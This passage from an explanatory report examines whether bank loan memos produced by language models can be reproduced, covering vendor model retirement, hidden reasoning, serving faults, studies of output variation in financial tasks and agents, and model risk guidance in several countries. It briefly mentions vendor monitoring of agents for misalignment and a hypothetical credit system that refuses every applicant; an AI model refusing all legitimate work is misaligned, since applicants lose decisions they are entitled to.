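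Once the vendor has retired a version, requests to it fail and the bank cannot replay them, however carefully it recorded its prompt and settings. There are partial exceptions, though none gives a bank the right to rerun an old file. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to some customers after a shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the model's parameters) and hopes to make past models available again, but it gives no date. Some cloud platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a version could remain available there for longer.

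When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down any version that a bank has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the bank's own examples. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its reusable prompts, which let customers store prompt text on its systems. A bank that relied on this feature needed to copy the text beforehand to keep a full record of the input to its old memos.

### What the customer can't see or store

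A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the memo begins, and the recommendation depends on all of them. By default, Anthropic omits this reasoning from Claude Opus 5's responses. A customer can request a summary but still pays for all the reasoning tokens. If a customer opts out of data storage, OpenAI's API returns the reasoning in encrypted form. In either case, the bank can file the memo, and perhaps a summary, without having seen the reasoning that led to the recommendation.

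Even stored reasoning is of limited use for replay. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that reasoning from these models works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If an outside auditor resubmits the bank's stored conversation from an account not linked to the bank's, Anthropic's system removes the reasoning and processes the request without it. The answer looks normal, and the auditor learns what was removed only by turning on an optional setting that lists it.

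The bank also can't tell from a single run how close a recommendation was. Some OpenAI models can return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which would show the 67% chance of "approve" in the earlier example. GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide them, so the bank would have to run the file many times and count how often each recommendation appears. The probabilities might not help much with a reasoning model, because by the time it writes the recommendation, its reasoning has probably determined what it will say.

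The vendor also controls the safety filters. OpenAI filters GPT-5.6 for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and says it changes these filters continuously. It also monitors GPT-6 Astra's work as an agent for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers or users intended, and can stop a conversation for review. Claude Fable 5.2 has filters too, and a customer can choose to have refused requests sent automatically to an older Claude model. Loan files should rarely trigger these checks, but a fraud team that asks about phishing emails or malicious software could get an answer one day and a refusal, or another model's answer, the next.

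A single model name can also cover many machines in different places. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page about using the model on Amazon Bedrock, lists one name for processing within the United States and another for processing worldwide. The customer picks the name, and Amazon decides where each request goes. OpenAI's responses include the processing tier that handled the request, which may differ from the one the customer asked for. The bank can log the tier, but it won't know which type of graphics card produced the memo.

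If the model searches the web, the bank does not control even the model's input. A memo that drew on news about the applicant's employer in 2026 will probably come out differently if it is regenerated in 2028, because the same search will return different pages. A fairly simple remedy is for the bank's own software to run the search, save the text it finds, and include that text in the prompt.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

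In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. The model names stayed the same throughout.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version that could handle longer prompts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a customer's request had gone to one of the wrong servers, their later requests were likely to go there too, so some customers had a bad experience for days while others noticed nothing.

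On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error on another group of servers. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions.

The remaining fault is the wrongly compiled sampling algorithm that Khatchadourian and Franco cited. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software on Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Different steps of the calculation used different number formats and ranked different tokens highest. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when it rewrote the sampling code, because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens, which gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and configurations.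 Anthropic then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

If the bank had used Claude Sonnet 4 for a loan memo on 31 August, its log would have shown the same model name, prompt and settings as in July, with no sign of a fault. Rerunning the file in October wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because Anthropic had repaired the servers by then. OpenAI designed its system fingerprint to alert customers to changes behind an unchanged model name, but has now deprecated it. A fingerprint also shows only that a configuration has changed, not whether the answers have become worse.

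A bank can watch for such changes by running the same test files every day and comparing the recommendations. This works better for large faults than for small ones. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to a wrong server, none of 50 daily test files would reach one on about two days in three. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

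### Running an open-weight model

A bank can instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own servers. It can then keep exact copies of the weights, prompt template, serving software and graphics-card drivers. It can set the temperature and seed on every request and turn on a batch-invariant mode. Because its own machines generate every token, it can also store the model's reasoning in full. No vendor can withdraw the model.

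Hardware is the hardest part to freeze. Cards fail and manufacturers replace them with new generations, and Cooper and colleagues found that moving to another type of card can change the text. A bank that wants exact replay for several years would need to set aside some old cards or use software that adds numbers in the same order on every card. Freezing the serving software also means going without security updates. The bank could update the system it uses for customers and keep each earlier version on an isolated machine for replay only.

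A firm that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company gives up much of this control. Snowflake scheduled OpenAI's two open-weight models and the closed Claude Opus 4 for withdrawal from its data platform on 1 May 2026 (*Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*). Customers can download the open models, unlike Claude Opus 4, and run them elsewhere. Suzuki's tests suggest that whether their output is repeatable will then depend on how the new host serves them.

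The cost depends heavily on volume. If a loan file contains 20,000 tokens and the model writes 3,400 tokens of reasoning and memo, each file costs 7.4 cents at OpenAI's standard September 2026 prices for GPT-6.1 Sol ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens). At 100,000 files a year, that is $7,400. A server with eight graphics cards, at an assumed rent of $3 per card per hour, costs about $210,000 a year if it runs all the time. If the bank could process each day's files in one hour overnight, the rent would fall to about $8,800. Staff, security, a spare server and the slower speed of a deterministic mode would add to both rental figures.

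The bank will probably also give up some quality, because the strongest models are usually closed. But if a firm freezes its model, the model's age soon matters more than this initial gap, because even today's best closed model will fall behind newer ones within two years. The firm can avoid this by keeping old versions only for replay, but it then has to store and maintain several complete systems.

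The table below sets these options against the three sources of difference between runs.

| What the bank fixes | Sampling variation | Numerical variation | Version change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero, where the vendor accepts it | Removes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Seed, where the vendor accepts it | Removes it on a best-effort basis | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Pinned version | Leaves it | Leaves it | Prevents a switch to a newer model until retirement, but leaves changes and faults in the vendor's software |
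| Own server with frozen weights and software, plus temperature zero or a seed | Removes it | Leaves it, because batches still vary | Removes it |
| The same server with a working batch-invariant mode | Removes it | Removes it while the type and number of cards stay the same | Removes it |

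## How much outputs vary on financial tasks

If a bank runs the same loan file through a generative model twice and gets two different memos, how much the memos differ depends on what the bank measures.

### Four measures of change

The strictest measure is the share of runs whose outputs are identical, character for character. Normalised edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. It ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1. Khatchadourian and Franco also define factual drift, which occurs when two outputs cite different sources or give figures that differ by more than 5%. The rate of changed decisions is the share of reruns that reach a different outcome, such as "decline" instead of "approve".

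Suppose the first memo on a file reads "Debt is 38% of income. Approve." The table compares it with three possible reruns.

| Second memo | Edit distance | Factual drift | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve. Debt is 38% of income. | 0.58 | No | No |
| Debt is 48% of income. Approve. | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| Debt is 38% of income. Decline. | 0.19 | No | Yes |

None of the reruns counts as identical. Moving "Approve" to the front produces by far the largest edit distance, although it changes nothing that matters to the bank or the applicant. Changing one digit puts a false figure in the file but produces only a very small edit distance.

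### Five models, three tasks and 480 runs

Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three tasks in 2025. In the retrieval task, software searched the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase for relevant passages, and the model used them to answer a question with a citation. In the second task, the model wrote a short client message with set fields and a required disclaimer. In the third, it turned a plain request, such as "Compute total amount across all transactions", into an SQL database query. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in all. Each cell in the table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature 0, then at 0.2.

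| Model | Retrieval | Client message | SQL query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%, 56.3% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100%, 87.5% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75%, 56.3% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3%, 25% | 87.5%, 87.5% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5%, 12.5% | 12.5%, 12.5% | 12.5%, 31.3% |

Raising the temperature to 0.2 affected retrieval far more than the other tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, up to 37.5% of the retrieval runs at that temperature also had a changed figure or citation. None of the tasks ends in a decision about a customer, so the results don't show how often such a decision would change.

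Khatchadourian and Franco's data support a weaker conclusion than the one they drew, which was that consistency falls as models grow and that the variation in very large models is "an emergent property of model architecture".

Sixteen runs is a small sample, even when all sixteen match. When all $n$ runs match, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, has a lower limit of $n/(n + 1.96^2)$. For 16 runs that is 16/19.84, or about 81%, so the perfect scores don't rule out a model that gives a different output on almost one run in five. The paper prints this interval next to the scores but still describes the small models as fully compliant.

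The gap between 100% and 12.5% is too large to be chance, but model size is only one possible cause. Qwen2.5-7B ran on a local machine, while the other four models ran on IBM's cloud. GPT-OSS-120B has a mixture-of-experts design and generates reasoning before its answer, so two runs have many more tokens on which they can diverge. Mistral Medium, whose size is listed only as "40B+", was less consistent than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The paper reports that GPT-OSS-120B scored 12.5% on all tasks and at both temperatures, but its table lists 31.3% for SQL at 0.2. The difference is five matching runs instead of two, which could easily be chance.

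### The same small model on two kinds of server

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence against the size explanation in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. In February 2025 they ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. One set had 282 questions on professional accounting. The table shows how often all ten runs produced the same text and how often they produced the same answer.

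| Model | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 91.1% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.1% | 89.0% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.7% | 23.4% | 39.0% |

Llama-3-8B is as small as the models that scored 100% in Khatchadourian and Franco's tests, but its text varied on nearly half the questions when it ran on a commercial service. When Atil and colleagues ran it on their own graphics cards without the usual speed optimisations, its output never changed. How a service runs a model therefore matters at least as much as the model's size.

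Answers varied much less than wording, but still enough to matter to an accountant. On 31% of the questions, GPT-4o was right on some runs and wrong on others. Some of these changes may be extraction errors, because the software used hard-coded rules to pull each answer from the text. Across all eight sets, longer outputs were associated with less agreement in both text and answers.

These tests used temperature zero. At a more typical 0.7, Nicholson's ratio of distinct answers to runs rose to 0.99 for both models, though the prompts were general rather than financial. This ratio is a poor guide to how often two runs differ. Over 30 runs, a model that always gives the same text scores 1/30, and one that alternates evenly between two texts scores only 2/30, even though two of its runs picked at random would differ about half the time.

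### Labels are steadier than prose

Wang and Wang (2025) ran the largest test on financial material, described in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*. They gave three OpenAI models the same tasks 50 times over 50 days, at temperature zero but with a new seed each time, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs.

Labels varied least when the task was to decide whether a sentence from a company report was forward-looking. GPT-4o-mini gave the same label in all 50 runs for 96% of the sentences. It also labelled texts as positive, negative or neutral, and any two runs agreed on more than 97.5% of them. But when it sorted sentences from the Federal Reserve's policy statements into five categories, all 50 runs agreed on only 56% of them.

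GPT-4o's predictions of whether a company's earnings would rise or fall were almost always the same across runs. Its estimates of the amount differed by 2% between runs on average, and were identical in every run for only 29% of cases. The older GPT-3.5-turbo's estimates differed by almost 10%. Summaries kept nearly the same meaning, by a standard measure of similarity, but their length varied by about 8.5%. When Wang and Wang used a separate model to rate the tone of summaries of management's commentary in annual reports, two runs matched only 84% of the time. A loan officer could therefore get a better impression of a company from one summary than from another.

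Much of this pattern follows from how many tokens a task needs and how many good alternatives the model has for each. At the 0.3% chance of a flip per token estimated earlier for a change of graphics card, a five-token label would change about 1.5% of the time and a 300-token memo about 60%. Adding categories to a classification task creates more borderline cases. A simple SQL query has few sensible forms because the grammar and the names in the database determine most of it. An answer based on retrieval has none of these limits, since the model chooses the wording and which passages to use and cite.

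Wang and Wang also found that repeated answers from the same model about the tone of news sentences agreed more often than answers from different human experts. This comparison favours the models because the human answers came from different people, so a fairer test would ask the same expert twice.

### What current models do

Studies that report averages tend to make variation in outputs look small. *QuantEval* (2026), a test of quantitative finance skills, ran three commercial models three times each at temperature 0.7, and their scores for knowledge and reasoning moved by less than one percentage point. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make three forecasts for each of 6,075 responses to a survey of finance chiefs, and about 96% of the variation was between responses, not between repeated forecasts. These results are reassuring for a researcher who pools thousands of answers, but they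 are much less informative about an individual customer, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A bank's overall approval rate could stay the same on a rerun even if some approved applicants were now rejected and the same number of rejected applicants were now approved.

On other tasks, outputs vary little even case by case. Nandi (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, asked seven models what share of its money each of 800 real households should hold in stocks. When Nandi sent the same prompt twice, the recommended share moved by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The advice moved much more when people changed their own answers. In a US survey, 41% of households changed their answer to a question about risk within two years, and the models' advice for those households moved by 24 to 35 points. For this kind of advice, a bank would gain more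 from checking the client's answer than from making the model repeatable. In a scripted test, asking one clarifying question reduced the effect of a mistaken answer from 33.5 points to 1.9.

Variation is much larger when a model has to plan an analysis and then reach a yes-or-no conclusion. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave models the same simulated data three times and asked whether the data showed that stock returns were predictable. Two runs disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, was much less consistent. When the data contained a weak real effect, all three of its runs agreed on only 15% of the samples. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) ran 480 data analyses with six models and found that some estimates led to different conclusions even at temperature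 zero.

### Agents that call tools

An agent that reviews a suspicious payment might check a sanctions list, look up the customer and calculate a risk score before it decides. If the bank reruns the review, the agent can reach the same decision from different evidence.

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined 2,957 recorded runs on two sets of 50 invented cases. In the compliance cases, agents chose to dismiss, investigate or escalate an alert. In the data cases, they repaired, escalated or quarantined a faulty record. The table shows the share of cases on which every run made the same decision, and the share on which every run also called the same tools in the same order.

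| Model | Runs per case | Compliance: decision, tools | Data: decision, tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100%, 100% | 94%, 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86%, 92% | 84%, 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68%, 66% | 94%, 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82%, 44% | 84%, 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72%, 44% | 64%, 20% |

The test was easier for the hosted models, in the last three rows, because they had fewer runs and so fewer chances for answers to differ. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. Some runs may also look more consistent than they were, because the software filled in a default such as "investigate" when it couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's answer. The logs also list a temperature of zero for Claude, although the requests never set one.

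*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites an earlier version of Khatchadourian's study as finding that small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. Khatchadourian has since dropped one of the three tasks because its totals and labels were inconsistent, and the revised paper doesn't count accuracy among its findings. GPT-OSS 20B's repeatability scores of 84% and 86% also aren't close to perfect. The claimed trade-off between repeatability and accuracy therefore needs better evidence.

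A later study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), tested newer models with fuller records. In July 2026, it ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 compliance and data cases, with default sampling. On average, 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's gave the most common decision for the case. With only three runs per case, one differing decision lowers a case's agreement to 67%. The averages therefore imply that the decision changed in roughly one case in six or seven, and that two runs of the same case disagreed about 10% to 12% of the time. That disagreement rate is close to the rate for Opus in the study of stock returns. Khatchadourian invented the cases to exercise each branch of the workflow, so real alerts could produce more or fewer changes.

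The agents' steps varied much more than their decisions. Only 52% of Terra's runs and 45% of Sonnet's followed the most common path for the case, where a path includes the tools called, their inputs and their results. Some differences were harmless changes of phrasing, but others changed the evidence the agent found. On one faulty record, all three Sonnet runs called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the case. But one run worded its search of past repairs differently and found nothing, while the other two found a note of 50 similar cases.

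The same paper gives a banking example of the repeatable errors described earlier. It compared two automated checks that decide whether a banking assistant may carry out an action, such as changing a customer's email address. Each check was run three times on up to 108 invented situations with known correct answers. The check that picked from fixed categories was more consistent, with 98.7% of its rulings matching its most common ruling for the same situation, against 93.1% for the check based on an ordinary language model. But it was right only 54.5% of the time, against 82.6% for the language model check. In 46 situations, the fixed-category check gave the same wrong ruling all three times.

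*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) found in tests on real credit applications that a system can be perfectly repeatable while losing the ability to tell applicants apart. In the extreme case, a system that refused everybody would give the same answer every time. A bank therefore needs to measure accuracy as well as repeatability.

### Ordering passages and fixing the format

A firm can remove some variation without changing the model's arithmetic. Retrieval software ranks passages by relevance and puts the best ones in the prompt. When two passages tie, the software may list them in either order, so the prompt can change between runs. Khatchadourian and Franco broke ties with fixed rules based on the section of the annual report and the passage's number. They blame unstable ordering for part of the variation in their earlier runs, but they also report in their appendix that different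 retrieval orders had no effect on consistency at temperature zero. The benefit of fixing the order is therefore uncertain, though it takes almost no effort.

Output schemas, such as the structured outputs described earlier, limit the model's choices, which probably helps explain why the client messages varied less than the retrieval answers. Schemas don't guarantee consistency, though. GPT-OSS-120B's outputs matched only 12.5% of the time even though it had to follow the same format. All five models also ran with the full set of controls, so the study can't show how much either ordering or schemas contributed.

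Khatchadourian and Franco also checked that the total from each SQL query was within 5% of a known figure. This catches serious errors, but it would pass two queries even if one total was 4% too high and the other 4% too low.

Restricting an agent's steps seems to reduce variation effectively. In a separate test in *DFAH-Bench*, two small local models had to reconcile financial records using the same four lookups every time. Over eight runs per case, the decisions, the text and the lookups were identical in all 99 cases with complete records. But such an agent can't make an extra enquiry when a case is unusual.

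### How many runs a bank needs

Like the Informa Connect article, *Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) treats a model's outputs as draws from a distribution. A few matching runs are not enough to estimate how often a rerun would change a bank's recommendation.

Suppose the bank wants to show that the change rate is below 1%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent reruns is

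$$(1 - p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the probability of seeing no change falls below 5% at 299 reruns. About 300 reruns without a change therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is under 1%. Sixteen clean reruns rule out only rates above about 17%. (The Wilson interval gives 19% because it allows for error in both directions.) For larger $n$, $n$ clean reruns rule out rates above about $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of the 300 reruns changes, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the bank would need about 475 reruns in total, with no second change, to get it back under 1%.

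The choice of applications matters as much as the number of runs. Rerunning one easy application 300 times shows only that this application is stable. Rerunning 300 randomly chosen applications once each estimates the average rate at which decisions change across the bank's customers, but an average of 1% could mean a 1% chance for everyone or a 50% chance for one applicant in 50 and none for the rest. The bank should therefore rerun its borderline applications several times each. For an application with a 62% chance of approval, like the earlier example, five runs would produce both approvals and denials about nine times in ten.

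The runs must also reflect normal conditions. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) reran a tool-using agent and found no differences in 800 episodes, which puts the change rate at no more than about 0.5%. Those runs handled one request at a time, with caching (the reuse of earlier calculations) switched off. Turning caching on changed the agent's steps in 36% of episodes at 16-bit precision and 75% at 4-bit. A bank that tests on an idle server with caching off could therefore find no differences, even if its customers would see them.

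At the earlier price of 7.4 cents per file, 300 reruns would cost about $22, so cost is no reason to stop at 16. The larger burden is repeating the test whenever the model changes. In a credit experiment by Han, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the bank's threshold and change the decision.

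## What model risk guidance asks: replication and independent checking

Model risk is the chance of harm from relying on a wrong or misused model. Supervisors in several countries have published guidance on managing it, and people who say that a bank's models must be reproducible often have this guidance in mind. In it, supervisors mostly ask for replication (an outsider can re-test the model and reach the same findings), which is different from repeatability (the same input gives the same output).

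A bank can have exact repeatability without independent replication, or the reverse. Suppose an analyst built a spreadsheet that scores loan applicants, then left without explaining where its weights came from. The spreadsheet gives an applicant the same score every time, but nobody can rebuild it or say why it should work. Suppose instead that another analyst estimates the default rate of a loan portfolio by simulating 10,000 loans with new random numbers on each run. Two runs rarely agree exactly, but another team can follow the analyst's notes, write its own program and get 4.1% where the analyst got 4.2%.

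### The American guidance of 2011

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was the main American text for 15 years. It told banks to document each model in enough detail that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. The passage doesn't require those parties to run the model and get the same number. The words "reproducible" and "replicate" do not appear in the guidance.

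The guidance still offers some support for requiring identical outputs. Developers had to demonstrate that a model was "robust and stable", and validators had to check whether small changes in the inputs caused unexpectedly large changes in the outputs. A loan model that approves an application and then refuses it when nothing in the file has changed looks like an extreme case of instability. But the guidance lists several responses to an unstable model, such as modifying it, relying on it less or limiting its use, and reserves rejection for models with deficiencies too severe to fix.

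In other passages, the Federal Reserve and OCC assumed that outputs will differ. They recommended reporting a range instead of a single figure where this would "avoid spurious precision". They also told banks to compare a model's results with those of alternative models, and warned that a difference does not necessarily mean the model is wrong. Validators should ask whether the difference is "within an expected or appropriate range", which implies a tolerance.

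This guidance never clearly covered loan memos, because a model's output had to be quantitative and a memo is text. However, the two agencies also wanted "a rigorous control process" for more qualitative methods. In *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, the OCC expected controls to match the risk of the work an AI system supported, whether or not the bank classified the system as a model.

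The handbook also distinguished models, whose estimates are uncertain, from tools, which apply fixed rules and produce results that are certain. The uncertainty it described is prediction error. A scorecard that gives an applicant the same score every time can still be wrong about whether that applicant will repay, so the distinction doesn't show that the OCC had accepted random outputs.

### The 2026 replacement and its third footnote

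On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new guidance as a shift toward a more flexible, principles-based approach.

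SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. Simple arithmetic no longer counts as a model, nor do deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. The documentation passage is now two sentences, which state that adequate documentation supports risk management and give examples such as keeping operations running and tracking recommendations. It no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with the model, and the guidance does not call for identical outputs.

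The new guidance also has less force. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. Supervisors would therefore not criticize a bank for poor documentation alone, but they could still act if that neglect endangered the bank.

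In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving." They tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The bank's loan memos are therefore outside SR 26-2, but the bank still has to govern them.

Despite the exclusion, generative models can affect models that remain in scope by supplying their inputs. Suppose a language model extracts an applicant's monthly income from payslips and passes it to a conventional scorecard. If it extracts $3,100 on one run and $3,400 on the next, the score may change. The Federal Reserve lists the quality of inputs among the factors that determine a model's risk, so whoever validates the scorecard should test how much the extracted income varies.

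The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that other rules on what banks do with AI outputs still apply. That seems right, but anyone who believes that American banks may use only models with identical outputs will have to find that requirement somewhere other than SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the examiners' handbook, said the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examiners.

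### Texts that come closer to reproducibility

The UK has the most demanding wording. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set it out in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. SS1/23's definition of a model allows for qualitative output, which can include a memo. The principles also cover vendor models and apply "regardless of technology".

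SS1/23 mentions reproducibility when it explains what makes a model risky. Uncertainty about a model's inputs and construction increases the risk, "including models where the results and findings cannot be easily repeated or reproduced". Such models get closer scrutiny, but the Prudential Regulation Authority doesn't forbid them. Banks sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, then validate those in the higher tiers more rigorously and monitor them more often.

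The passage on documentation is stricter and says that an independent third party with relevant expertise should be able to "replicate any parameter estimation and model results". For a scorecard, the third party would fit the same equation to the same historical loans and check that the weights match. An outsider can't do this for a vendor's language model, because the vendor estimated its billions of parameters on data that the bank doesn't have. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't help, because sampling isn't the obstacle. For vendor models, however, the Prudential Regulation Authority asks only for enough documentation "to validate the firm's use of the model".

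"Model results" could mean every individual output or the findings that developers report, such as accuracy on a set of test files. If it means every output, the bank must be able to regenerate each loan memo, which few vendors' services allow. The context favours the second meaning, because the sentence belongs to a principle on documenting model development, which lists data, methodology, performance tests and limitations but not decisions about individual customers. Still, the word "any" is broad and the text doesn't specify how closely replicated results must match, so a cautious British bank might reasonably ask its supervisor. The Prudential Regulation Authority clarified in *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) that the expectations in SS1/23 are not conditions for approving a bank's internal capital models.

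Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, states in *Guideline E-23* (2025) that institutions should establish "clear, consistent, and repeatable practices for developing models". Here, "repeatable" describes people's working methods. Institutions should also document how to set up and run each model. For the loan memo, that would mean recording at least the model version, the prompt, the temperature and any sampling filter. According to the law firm DWW, the previous version of the guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, whereas the new one covers any model that turns input data into results. OSFI's *Backgrounder* adds that the guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach.

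Version change causes more difficulty under E-23 than sampling does. OSFI wants institutions to monitor version updates and to review a model when its algorithms, parameters or supporting components change. It also wants them to keep a retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. A bank that rents its model can't do that once the vendor shuts it down. OSFI tells institutions to work out what extra steps they need when retiring a third-party model, but doesn't specify any.

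BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, comes closest to the popular summary of the rules. Under the heading "Ensuring accurate, robust and reproducible results", its *Big data and artificial intelligence* states that "It should also be possible to reproduce the results of an algorithm." It gives the example of a later test by an independent third party, and says the purpose is to let people inside and outside the firm understand and verify the results "at least to a certain degree". This fits replication better than a character-by-character match. BaFin also wants firms to document why they chose a model and how they calibrated and validated it, and to store the calibration and validation data for highly risk-sensitive decisions.

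In one of BaFin's examples, a bank searches companies' annual reports for keywords and uses a random forest, a large collection of randomly generated decision trees, to supplement its credit ratings. This example only partly supports accepting sampled text, because the randomness is in how the bank builds the forest. Once built, the forest will normally rate the same report the same way every time.

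The example also has a credit analyst make the final decision if the random forest and the established rating differ significantly. A bank could use a similar safeguard for loan memos by running each loan file twice and sending it to an underwriter whenever the two recommendations differ. For the example file from the first section, the recommendations would differ 49% of the time at temperature 1 and 1% at 0.2.

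European Union law is strictest about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks need permission to use these models, and the ECB (2025) publishes a guide to how it interprets the conditions for permission. Article 175 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to document the theory, assumptions, data and mathematical basis of their statistical rating models, and the circumstances in which they don't work well. The consultancy Management Solutions lists "robust documentation" among the guide's overarching principles. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the guide's new section on machine learning is meant to ensure that models using it are adequately explainable.

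A bank also has to know when it has changed one of these approved models and when it has only maintained it. BaFin and Germany's central bank wrote in 2021 that machine learning blurs this distinction, which is essential to supervision. They were referring to models that a bank retrains often. The same difficulty arises when a vendor repairs its serving software without changing the model's name, but then the bank may not know that anything has happened.

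The table shows how far each text reaches and what force it has.

| Text | Who it is for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative AI | In effect, but not enforceable |
| Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23 | UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with approved internal capital models | In effect since 17 May 2024 |
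| OSFI, Guideline E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions in Canada, including insurers | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| BaFin, principles on algorithms | Financial firms that BaFin supervises | Guidance since June 2021, described as preliminary ideas |
| ECB, guide to internal models | Banks that need the ECB's permission for internal capital models | In effect, last updated in June 2026 |

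### Validating a draw of text

The 2011 guidance divided validation into a check of conceptual soundness, an analysis of outcomes, and ongoing monitoring, and SR 26-2 keeps this division. American banks no longer have to apply this three-part approach to generative models, but it is still a sensible way to test them. The British and Canadian texts set similar expectations.

For a scorecard, conceptual soundness means that the theory, the data and the choice of variables make sense. A validator can't examine a vendor's language model this way. The Federal Reserve accepts that, for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory. The validator can still question the bank's own choices, including the prompt, the temperature, any sampling filter and the order of the documents in the file.

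Checking conceptual soundness also includes sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input slightly and sees how the output responds. Suppose the validator lowers the applicant's income by 1%. Comparing one memo from before the change with one from after would show almost nothing, because two runs on the unchanged file already disagree 49% of the time at temperature 1. With 200 runs of each version, a fall in the approval rate from 67% to 57% would be just over two standard errors, about the smallest drop the validator could distinguish from chance.

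Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. If a scorecard predicts that 4% of a group will default, the bank later counts how many did. With a memo, the bank first has to extract something countable, such as the recommendation or the stated income. It can check the income against the payslips the same day. Checking the recommendation takes years because the bank has to observe repayment, and it never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. For models with long horizons, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended adding "early warning" measures that start soon after the model goes into use. Checking the facts in memos could be one of these measures.

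The two agencies also wrote about back-testing, which compares forecasts with later results: "The purpose is to test the model, not individual forecast values." For a sampled model, this means judging the whole spread of outputs. If approval is the right answer for the example file, the model should score 0.67 on it, but a single run will record either 1 or 0. Over 1,000 files these errors largely cancel, so one run per file gives a fair estimate of overall accuracy.

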